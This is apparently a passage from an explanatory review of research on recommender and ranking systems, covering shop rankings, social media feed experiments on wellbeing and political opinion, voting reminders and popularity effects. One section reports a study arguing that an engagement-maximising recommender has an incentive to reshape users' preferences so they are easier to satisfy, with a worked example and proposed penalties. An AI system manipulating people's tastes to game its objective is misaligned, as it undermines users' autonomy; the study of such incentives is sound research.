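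The numbers are invented, but the paper proves that this can happen. It also finds that shoppers as a whole gain from the assistant when the shop stocks a broad range. An accurate ranking can therefore still leave some people with worse purchases, and testing its accuracy would not reveal this.

### When the seller's interests differ from the buyer's

Some shops appear to rank products partly by their own profit. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large online retailer that randomly gave some customers personalised rankings and others the same list of bestsellers. Customers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. The researchers inferred from the rankings that the retailer's software gave some weight to profit. Personalised rankings still substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase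 is worth to people and what they pay. The comparison with a bestseller list doesn't show how much more customers would have gained from a ranking that ignored profit.

What people do after a purchase is more direct evidence of whether it was a good one than consumer surplus, which is estimated using a model of how people choose. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, report a two-year experiment with 9 million customers of Wayfair, a furniture retailer that employs Zuber. Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10 percent less likely to return what they bought than those who saw bestsellers, and 2.3 percent more likely to buy again in the same category. The researchers also simulated a privacy rule that erases a shopper's browsing history after seven days without a visit. With less data, the recommendations became worse, and the average benefit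 to a shopper fell from $25 to $18.

In the video-on-demand study's simulations, the ranking that maximised profit gave consumers 8.44 percent less surplus than the ranking that was best for them, and up to 28.7 percent less for some sets of films. But consumers were no worse off under the profit-maximising ranking than under several common kinds of recommender, which also aren't designed to maximise consumer surplus.

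Greminger found even less conflict between revenue and consumer welfare on Expedia. He built rankings to maximise revenue, bookings or consumer welfare, and in his simulations each of them beat both a random order and Expedia's own order on all three measures. Appealing hotels bring in so many more bookings that promoting expensive, unappealing ones doesn't raise revenue. Other economists used a different model on the same data and found a substantial conflict. Greminger counts only revenue that is a percentage of the price, not payments for sponsored places, so his result applies best to sites that earn their money mainly from commission.

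In the British government report *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, Human and Jones (2024) asked 8,009 people to pick headphones in a simulated shop with 432 products. They first asked each person what they wanted and how much they would pay, then used the answers to score every product for that person.

| Ranking | Chose their best match | Average spending compared with the best match |
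|---|---|---|
| Consumer-focused | 19% | £3.41 more |
| Commercial, with some weight on preferences | 6.6% | £7.96 more |
| Random | 2.6% | £15.60 less |
| Based on household income | 1.5% | £17.17 more |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same score defined the best match and ordered the consumer-focused list. Participants also weren't spending their own money. The spending figures are more useful, since they show that a ranking can match people's preferences and still lead them to spend more. Random order kept some people from finding a product they preferred. Of those who saw it and missed their best match, 70 percent said they would switch to that product once they had seen it, even though it was more expensive. Sponsored labels made no significant difference to what people chose overall.

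Amazon has an additional motive when it ranks products because it sells its own brands alongside everyone else's. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recorded shoppers' search results with a browser extension and found that Amazon's brands ranked above other products with similar observable features. In a later field experiment that hid these brands, the same researchers estimated that removing them would cut consumer surplus by 5.4 percent in the short run (*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, 2025). Moving them down the results didn't help consumers overall either, because some shoppers like them and benefit from finding them quickly. Farronato and colleagues disclose that Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the team had finished the research.

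So a platform can favour its own products and still serve buyers, but this result applies only to products that already exist. If outside sellers expect to lose the top places whatever they do, they have less reason to develop better products, and an experiment lasting a few weeks can't measure that effect.

### Time spent on feeds

Social media users mostly spend time rather than money, and ranking increases how much time they spend. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* that Facebook and Instagram users whom they had moved to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election spent substantially less time on those platforms. Time spent is a poor guide to what people want, so this result doesn't show whether people would choose to spend less time there if they could.

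In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let some participants set screen-time limits on their own phones that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 78 percent set ones that constrained them and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. People who trusted their own future choices would have no reason to restrict them, and *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people's use of these apps conflicts with what they want on reflection.

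The team also paid some people to use social media less for a while, and they kept using it less after the payments stopped. This suggests that use is partly a habit, in which using social media now makes people want to use it more later. Using an economic model fitted to these results, the team estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. The experiment doesn't show how much of that comes from ranking. Such problems may not require personalized ranking, since people also struggle to limit television, which for decades had the same schedule for everyone.

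Giving up a platform altogether is a stronger test of its effect on wellbeing. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Gentzkow recruited 2,743 Facebook users. Among those willing to leave for less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Leaving freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it with family and friends and some watching television alone. It improved their wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks later they were still using Facebook less than the control group, so many had evidently misjudged how much they would miss it.

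Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains in a much larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election. Among about 20,000 Facebook users, those who deactivated for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who deactivated for only the first week. Among about 15,600 Instagram users, the gain was 0.04 standard deviations. The Facebook gain would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile.

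The gains look real but are too small to support the idea that social media is a major cause of unhappiness for the average adult. Some groups may gain more than the average, and the team's exploratory analysis suggested that the improvement from leaving Instagram came from women under 25. The participants' friends stayed on the platforms, so the results don't include any platform-wide effect.

### Users who train the recommender

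People can also respond to a recommender by changing what they click on. A Spotify listener may skip a song they enjoy because they don't want a week of similar ones. Sarah Cen, a computer scientist, describes an experiment on this behaviour in *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, an article for the company that supplied the participants. She and her colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They told some that the player learned from likes and dislikes, others that it learned from listening time, and the rest nothing about how it worked. Separately, they told half the participants that their behaviour would shape their own recommendations, and the other half that it would be used only for general statistics.

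Everyone had the same player and the same songs, so a recommender that treats reactions as pure taste would predict no difference between the groups, but both comparisons showed significant differences. People who expected personal recommendations, for example, used the like and dislike buttons more. Some behaviours that the instructions hadn't mentioned also changed, which Cen takes as a sign that participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Many participants said that they adapted their behaviour in this way on Spotify and TikTok too.

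The article doesn't report how large these effects are, and people in a short study who have just read about an algorithm probably think about it more than they do at home. But if the behaviour is common, it complicates the revealed-preference problem. One listener may skip a song because they dislike it, while another likes it but doesn't want the system to recommend too much of the same. Users who strategise successfully get better feeds, but those who misunderstand the system may train it to show them things they don't want.

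### Whose preferences are they?

Recommendations may change people's tastes, beyond the habits that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found, but this is hard to prove. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) describes an experiment in which Spotify's podcast recommendations led people to stream more podcasts but reduced the variety that each person streamed. The listeners may have developed narrower tastes, or they may have kept the same tastes and played whatever was easiest to reach. To find out which, researchers would have to remove the recommendations and see whether the narrower listening lasted.

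*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) points out that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to make users easier to satisfy. Suppose a user with mixed interests reads ten posts a week and clicks on five. If the system showed only celebrity quarrels instead, the user would click on three posts in the first week, but would develop a taste for quarrels and click on eight in each later week. Over ten weeks, the mixed feed would get 50 clicks and the quarrels 75. A ranker that scores only immediate reactions has no such incentive, though it can still change tastes by accident.

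The paper proposes that designers check for this before they release a system. They would use past data to model how users' preferences respond to what they see, then predict the changes a new recommender would cause. They would compare these changes with a set of "safe shifts", such as how a user's tastes would have developed without the system, and penalise the recommender for straying too far from them. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement.

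The weak point is the choice of baseline. Nobody's tastes develop without outside influence, such as from friends, advertisers or radio stations, and some changes that a recommender causes are welcome. A listener whom it gradually leads from pop to jazz may be grateful, and a penalty on unusual change would discourage this along with harmful changes. Carroll and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each one either permitted influence that people wouldn't want or was too cautious to be useful.

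Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, asks whether people can be themselves on a ranked feed. He uses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. A smoker who longs to quit wants cigarettes but doesn't endorse that desire, and in that sense isn't acting as their authentic self. Recommenders learn from behaviour, so they feed the desires people endorse and the ones they don't. But Brown also thinks that authenticity requires self-knowledge, which recommenders can help with. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it called "sapphic".

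Casey Doyle, another philosopher, objects to learning about oneself in this way. A recommender makes predictions from what similar people did, and Doyle argues that someone who accepts such a prediction about their own mind stops making up their mind for themselves. Brown replies that the software prompted a question, which House answered herself rather than deferring to the software. Looking at how similar people have fared is also a sensible way to approach some decisions, such as whether to have children.

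This reply works for House, but it depends on the feed reflecting the person fairly. Brown gives the example of a progressive Muslim woman who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslims. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives, but she is actually seeing the posts because of the part of London she lives in. Brown therefore wants platforms to explain their recommendations, including whether "users like you" means people who behave similarly or people who live nearby. Engineers can't yet do this well for the most complex systems.

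He also wants users to have more control, but admits that this could hinder self-discovery, since House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. As a compromise, he suggests that the system ask users questions, such as whether someone who often reads posts popular with a certain group would like more of them.

A feed could create a desire that the person then comes to endorse, which is a harder problem for Brown. The user with a new taste for celebrity quarrels might be happy with it, and would pass Frankfurt's test. The philosopher John Christman has argued that the history of a desire matters too, and that a desire is a person's own only if they would not have resisted the way it developed, had they been paying attention. By that standard, the jazz listener's taste is probably their own, but the taste for quarrels is the user's own only if they would have gone along with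 the plan. The user can't apply Christman's test without an explanation of why the quarrels kept appearing.

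## Whether feeds change political opinions

Several teams have changed people's feeds and then surveyed them about politics, and their results seem to conflict. In 2020, researchers took Facebook and Instagram users off the ranked feed for three months and found no change in their political attitudes. In 2023, another team put X users onto the ranked feed for seven weeks, and the users' opinions moved to the right. The surveys also measured different things. Some questions asked for opinions on issues or current events, while others asked about partisanship (which party a person identifies with) or affective polarization (how much more warmly a person feels towards their own political side than towards the other). Researchers usually measure affective polarization by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

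### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the 2020 experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and describe it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group of consenting American users saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking. The samples were about 23,000 users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the policy school where Guess teaches. Meta could not censor the findings, and the academics had the final say over the text. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the partnership, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

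Under the new order, posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent of the Facebook feed, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 percent, while the share from moderate sources rose. Uncivil posts fell by almost half, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Participants also spent less time on Facebook and Instagram and moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube. Yet their political attitudes stayed close to those of people who kept the ranked feed. The researchers found no significant difference in polarization on issues, in polarization in feelings about the parties, or in political knowledge.

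The smallest effect on affective polarization that the study could detect was about 0.03 SD, so this null result doesn't rule out smaller effects. A change of 0.03 SD is very little for one person over a few weeks, but it is close to the average yearly rise in the United States. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimate that affective polarization there rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or a little under 0.03 SD a year. The experiment therefore rules out an effect much larger than one year of the national trend, but a smaller effect could still add up over a decade of use.

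Guess and colleagues caution that three months may be too short for opinions to change, and that people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked.

Two related experiments in the same partnership each changed one part of the Facebook feed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users produced no measurable change on eight preregistered measures, including belief in false claims. The other experiment removed reshared posts, which carry much of the political news. That didn't change polarization either, though people who saw no reshares knew less about recent news.

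### Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the comparison group in Guess and colleagues' study had not been using Facebook's normal feed. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

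The full list is still secret. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, draws on a leaked memo that describes twelve of the 63, which he helped write for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to how likely the software rated it to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 70 percent likely lost 70 percent of its reach. Others demoted news publishers with low quality ratings and posts with keywords about voter fraud. Meta withdrew many of these measures within weeks of the election and brought them back after the attack.

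Bagchi and colleagues found in a separate Facebook dataset that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent from election day. The drop overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures caused the whole drop, the normal ranked feed would have shown about 68. If they had also been in force throughout the experiment, the figure would be about 78. The measures may therefore account for between a fifth and a half of the ranked feed's apparent reduction in untrustworthy content. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and because false claims may have surged after the election.

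Jackson reports that the original researchers stood by their methods and results and said they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

The criticism is strongest against the claim that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation. It is weaker against the null result on attitudes, where the emergency measures could have made an effect either easier or harder to detect. They removed untrustworthy posts from the ranked feed, so the two groups' feeds differed more than usual in untrustworthy content, and attitudes still didn't diverge. But they also made the ranked feed calmer than usual, so the difference in hostile posts was probably smaller than in an ordinary month. A test against Facebook's everyday ranking might have found a larger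 effect. Bagchi and colleagues add that platforms don't have to announce ranking changes, so a company could change its ranking to look better during a study.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without the company's help. They recruited participants through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on their assigned feed. Of the 6,043 people who entered, 4,965 completed the final survey.

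About three-quarters of the participants were already using the ranked feed, and the rest were using the chronological one. The team randomly assigned feeds within each group, which created two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed gives the effect of turning ranking on. The same comparison among the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed gives the effect of turning it off.

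Turning ranking on moved an index of opinions about policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who switched to the ranked feed gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, less favourably. The shift came almost entirely from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

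Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6 percent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed. In a group of 1,000 such users, turning ranking on would lead about 55 more people to give that answer, with a confidence interval of 8 to 102. This is a net figure, since some people may have changed their minds in the opposite direction.

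Turning ranking off had no comparable effect. The opinion index moved by 0.02 SD, well within chance, and 22.4 percent of those who switched to the chronological feed called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 23.4 percent of those who stayed on the ranked feed. Neither turning ranking on nor turning it off affected partisanship or affective polarization. The only switch both teams tested was from a ranked feed to a chronological one, and the results led to the same conclusion for X and Meta's platforms.

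Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people kept following. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in both the ranked and chronological feeds of a participant. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the ranked feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. Political activists' posts made up 27.3 percent of the ranked feed, compared with 21.5 percent of the chronological one, while news organisations' posts made up 11.3 percent, compared with 26.7 percent.

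People who first saw the ranked feed during the experiment began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. By the end, 11.7 percent of them followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The extra follows were mainly of conservative activists. These follows still affect what people see after the ranking stops, because a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would contain about 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

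Someone who has used the ranked feed for years will already have followed such accounts. Turning the ranking off doesn't undo those follows, so they still see much of the political material they care about. This would also explain why switching off Facebook's ranking in 2020 did not change people's attitudes, since most users had only ever used the ranked feed.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the team see whom they followed, and the experiment doesn't show that the new follows caused the change in opinion. An opinion can also last without anybody repeating the arguments for it. People had chosen their original feeds themselves, and those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a degree. Reweighting the two groups to match on such traits didn't remove the asymmetry,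 but people who seek out the chronological feed may differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as a stronger wish to control what they see.

The direction of the shift depends on which posts the ranking favours. In the summer of 2023, X's ranking promoted conservative posts to both Democrats and Republicans. Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before, may not be entirely responsible for this tilt, since an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016. A ranking without such a tilt might not change the average opinion.

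### Hostile posts and slanted videos

Switching a whole feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how X ranked one kind of post. Their browser extension sent each participant's "For You" feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them.

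The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three days were for baseline measurements. It consisted of two separate trials, and 1,256 people finished. In the first trial, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the second, it added hostile posts that came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's politics. Each trial had a control group whose feeds were left unchanged.

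People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on the 100-point scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the national trend. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, from 0.15 to 4.06 in the first trial and from −4.79 to −0.17 in the second. But the two trials used different people and found effects in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is better evidence than either trial alone. Most participants (74 percent) said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

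The two trials had effects of about the same size, although they changed exposure by very different amounts. Hostile posts initially made up 10.6 percent of what participants saw. The first trial cut this exposure by 91 percent, removing nearly ten posts in every hundred, while the second raised it by 23 percent, adding two to three in every hundred. Adding a few hostile posts may do as much harm as removing many does good, or the true effects may differ by an amount that trials of this size can't detect.

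When asked within the feed, people reported feeling about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. The emotional effects were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. The change in warmth lasted until that survey, but the team sent it out a day after the feeds returned to normal and did not measure warmth again.

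Hiding hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Likes and reposts did fall slightly, though, and the trial could have missed a small loss of engagement, which might discourage a platform from adopting the change. Teams in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge have also used browser extensions to rerank feeds for several other goals.

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", because its recommendations seemed to lead viewers to ever more extreme videos. Researchers call this pattern a "rabbit hole" and distinguish it from a "filter bubble", in which recommendations mostly match what a person has already watched without becoming more extreme.

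Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether slanted recommendations polarize people's political opinions in four experiments with 8,883 people. They showed participants real videos about gun control or the minimum wage in a copy of YouTube's interface. After each video, a participant chose the next from four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. People watched up to five videos, which took 23 minutes on average.

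The slant changed what people watched but barely moved their opinions on the issue. Liberals in the slanted version chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals in the balanced one, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The exceptions on opinion were both in one of the four experiments, where conservatives shifted by 0.03 and moderates who started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05 on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The first video that moderates saw, which the team picked at random, slightly affected their opinions, so the survey could detect persuasion.

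The null results do not rule out an effect. Among conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the data are compatible with a shift of up to 0.04, equivalent to 16 in every 100 people moving one step to the right on each of the five-point questions. That would be a respectable effect for 23 minutes of video.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that increasingly extreme videos change viewers' opinions. Viewers watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and the escalation made no difference to their opinions. The team also found that YouTube's real recommendations became slightly more moderate after an extreme video. But the recommendations they collected were not based on personal viewing histories, and YouTube had already changed its system in 2019, after the criticism began. The experiments also provide little evidence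 about the effects of years of viewing, or about a small group of unusually susceptible people.

### Leaving the platform altogether

The deactivation experiment that found small gains in wellbeing before the 2020 election also measured political outcomes. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid 27 percent of the participants $150 each to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. They paid the rest, the control group, $25 each to stay off for the first week only, so that both groups would be equally aware of taking part in an experiment.

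Leaving either platform had effects close to zero on affective polarization, issue polarization and belief in the legitimacy of the election, but it reduced political participation, mainly online. People who left Facebook seemed to know less about general news, though they may also have believed fewer of the false stories circulating at the time. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar effect on knowledge from an experiment during the 2022 French election.

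The finding on false stories is weak, and other data give little sign that heavy users are more likely to believe false claims. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, tracked the online activity of 624 Americans during the 2020 campaign and 1,010 during the Covid-19 pandemic, and regularly asked them whether claims from widely shared stories were true. People who spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram were no worse at judging the claims. This is a correlation, and time spent is a crude measure because it counts an hour of cooking videos the same as an hour of conspiracy theories.

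The 2020 result on polarization differs less than it appears to from that of the smaller Facebook deactivation experiment of 2018, which found that four weeks away reduced an index of political polarization. About half of that reduction came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand one party's point of view better than the other's. Staying off Facebook changes the answer because it changes the news people see. The 2018 experiment found no significant effect on the questions about warmth towards the parties either.

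### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What changed | How long | Starting point | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological | 3 months | Ranked feed | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking on | Chronological feed to ranked | 7 weeks | Chronological feed | Policy and news opinions 0.12 SD more conservative; no change in polarization |
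| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking off | Ranked feed to chronological | 7 weeks | Ranked feed | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | Ranked feed | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted or balanced recommendations | 23 minutes | Copy of YouTube | Little or no change |
| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook or Instagram | 6 weeks | Normal use | Polarization effects close to zero |

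The length of an experiment explains little of the pattern in the results. The longest experiment found no effect, while one of the shortest changed how people felt about their political opponents. Length may matter more for whether an effect lasts, but none of these teams followed up for long.

What the researchers changed matters more. Removing hostile posts changes a feed in one direction, whereas switching to a chronological feed makes several changes that may offset one another. On Facebook, the switch reduced incivility but also showed people more politics and more untrustworthy sources. The reduction in incivility was also small. Uncivil posts made up only about 3 percent of the ranked Facebook feed, so halving them removed one or two posts in a hundred, compared with the nearly ten in a hundred that Piccardi and colleagues removed. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited only people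 whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics. If hostile posts are what polarizes people, reordering a feed that is mostly family photographs would do little to reduce polarization.

Some political opinions are easier to change than others. Most Americans chose a party long before they joined social media, and seven weeks of posts are unlikely to change that. Their opinions are much less settled on questions that are new to them, such as whether prosecutors are treating a candidate fairly. A survey that measured only partisanship and affective polarization would have missed the effect on X entirely. This may partly explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook, though they also asked about issues.

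The feed people started on is the only difference that a single experiment has tested directly. Gauthier and colleagues used the same questions, period and platform for both groups. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on Facebook, where it would require people who had not used the ranked feed. The obvious candidates would be people with new accounts.

None of these experiments could measure platform-wide effects either, a limitation that *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes for the Facebook experiment. If politicians post insults because insults rank higher, people with chronological feeds see those insults too.

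### From opinions to votes

Elections depend on who votes as well as what voters think. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook may have reduced net votes for Trump, but the votes were self-reported and the effect missed the significance threshold they had set in advance. They had made that threshold stricter because testing many outcomes makes some look significant by chance. They also checked turnout against official voting records and found almost no effect. However, a sample of 20,000 can't reliably detect a change in turnout much smaller than one percentage point, and platform messages have smaller effects than that.

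*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) measured one such effect during the 2012 presidential election. Facebook showed most adult American users a banner above the feed with a reminder to vote, a link to polling places, an "I'm Voting" button and the names of friends who had pressed it. Most users could also see stories in their feeds about friends who had voted. One percent of users received neither the banner nor the stories. The researchers matched 15 million users to public voting records in 13 states.

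Turnout was 74.08 percent among people assigned to both messages and 73.91 percent among those assigned to neither. After adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.24 percentage points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44, or about two extra voters per 1,000 people. Even in an experiment this large, the effect was barely distinguishable from zero because the control group, at about 150,000 people, was such a small share of users.

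The message also seems to have reached people through their friends. Each close friend who was assigned the banner raised a person's own chance of voting by about 0.10 points, and users had about five close friends on average. The stories in the feed had no such effect on friends. To turn these figures into national totals, the team multiplied by the 14.5 million matched users who had been assigned both messages, then divided by 0.40, because the 13 states held about 40 percent of the country's registered voters:

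direct effect = 0.0024 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 90,000 votes

effect through friends = 5 × 0.001 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 180,000 votes

The interval for the direct figure runs from about 11,000 to 160,000. In an earlier version of the experiment, during the 2010 congressional elections, the estimated total was 340,000 votes, again mostly through friends.

A recent laboratory study suggests far larger effects. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that audited the values in X's feed, showed 534 Americans an imitation of Facebook with posts about special elections. Half of them also saw three reminders to vote in a fictional election in their own state. All participants said before and after whether they planned to vote in it. The number who said yes rose from 141 to 162 among the 267 people who saw the reminders, and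 from 146 to 156 among the 267 who didn't.

The researchers describe this as a 14.9 percent increase, against 6.8 percent in the control group, and estimate that repeated reminders could bring out two to three million more voters in a national election. In absolute terms, the reminders added 11 people out of 267 beyond the control group's rise, or about 41 in every 1,000. That is 17 times the effect that Jones and colleagues measured in voting records.

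The paper reports a highly significant difference between the groups, but its test compares the percentage increases. The published statistics imply that 26 people with reminders changed their answer to yes and 5 changed it from yes, compared with 15 and 5 without them. Comparing those changes directly gives a z-score of about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the extra 11 people could be due to chance. Saying yes on a screen a minute after a reminder also takes no effort, and many people who intend to vote stay at home, so measured turnout is a better guide to what a platform can do.

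Epstein and colleagues found a larger change in how people said they would vote. Support for a bond referendum, in which voters decide whether their government may borrow money, rose from 68 to 103 people among those who saw the pop-up reminders and from 64 to 65 among those who didn't. The reminders mentioned a recent natural disaster in the participant's state, which may have given people a reason to approve the borrowing. The election was hypothetical, so nobody had heard a campaign against the bond.

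Even the small measured effect could matter if a platform reminded only one party's supporters to vote, and Epstein and colleagues warn that outsiders would struggle to notice. If reminders raise turnout by 0.24 percentage points, sending them to 10 million of a party's supporters would bring out about 24,000 more voters, spread across the country. In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia by fewer than 12,000 votes. The effect through friends could be twice as large, but some of those friends would vote for the other party.

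## How visible popularity makes hits larger and harder to predict

Facebook's voting reminder in 2012 reached some people through their friends, so one person's response changed another's. When a site shows download counts or sorts items by popularity, each person's choice similarly affects others by changing what the next person sees. Early popularity brings exposure, which brings more popularity. Social scientists call this process cumulative advantage. Because of it, luck in the first few choices can determine which song becomes a hit.

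### Two equally good songs

Suppose two equally good songs, A and B, start with one download each. Each new listener downloads one of them, and picks each song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener is equally likely to pick either. If that listener picks A, then A has two of the three downloads, so the second listener picks A with probability 2/3.

| Listeners so far | Possible downloads (A–B) | Probability of each result |
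|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–1, 1–2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3–1, 2–2, 1–3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4–1, 3–2, 2–3, 1–4 | 1/4 |

The pattern continues, so after n listeners there are n + 1 possible results, all equally likely. When 98 people have listened and the songs have 100 downloads between them, A is as likely to have one download as 50 or 99. In the long run A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 50 percent chance that one of the two songs ends up with more than three-quarters of all downloads. If listeners ignored the counts and tossed a coin instead, A's share after 10,000 downloads would be between 49 and 51 percent about 95 percent of the time.

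The share settles because each download changes it less than the one before. The first listener moves A's share from 50 percent to either 67 or 33 percent, while the thousandth moves it by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. Whichever song the first listener picks has a 75 percent chance of finishing ahead. Someone who saw only the final chart would probably think the winner was the better song.

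Real listeners also care about the music, and nobody can rerun history to check whether a famous song would have been famous anyway. Three researchers found a way to approximate such a rerun.

### The music market

For their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth to an independent group, which saw only the names of bands and songs, and divided the rest among eight "worlds". People in a world also saw how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, and counts were not shared between worlds, so each was a separate run of the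 same experiment.

The team ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, the worlds listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, a simple form of ranking by popularity.

The researchers measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all:

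Gini = average difference in share between two songs ÷ (2 × average share)

Four songs with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the downloads, for example, have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. The team measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, taken over all songs and all pairs of worlds. A song with 3 percent of downloads in one world and 7 percent in another contributes a difference of 4 points. For comparison, they split the independent group at random into two halves 1,000 times and measured how much the songs' shares differed between the halves.

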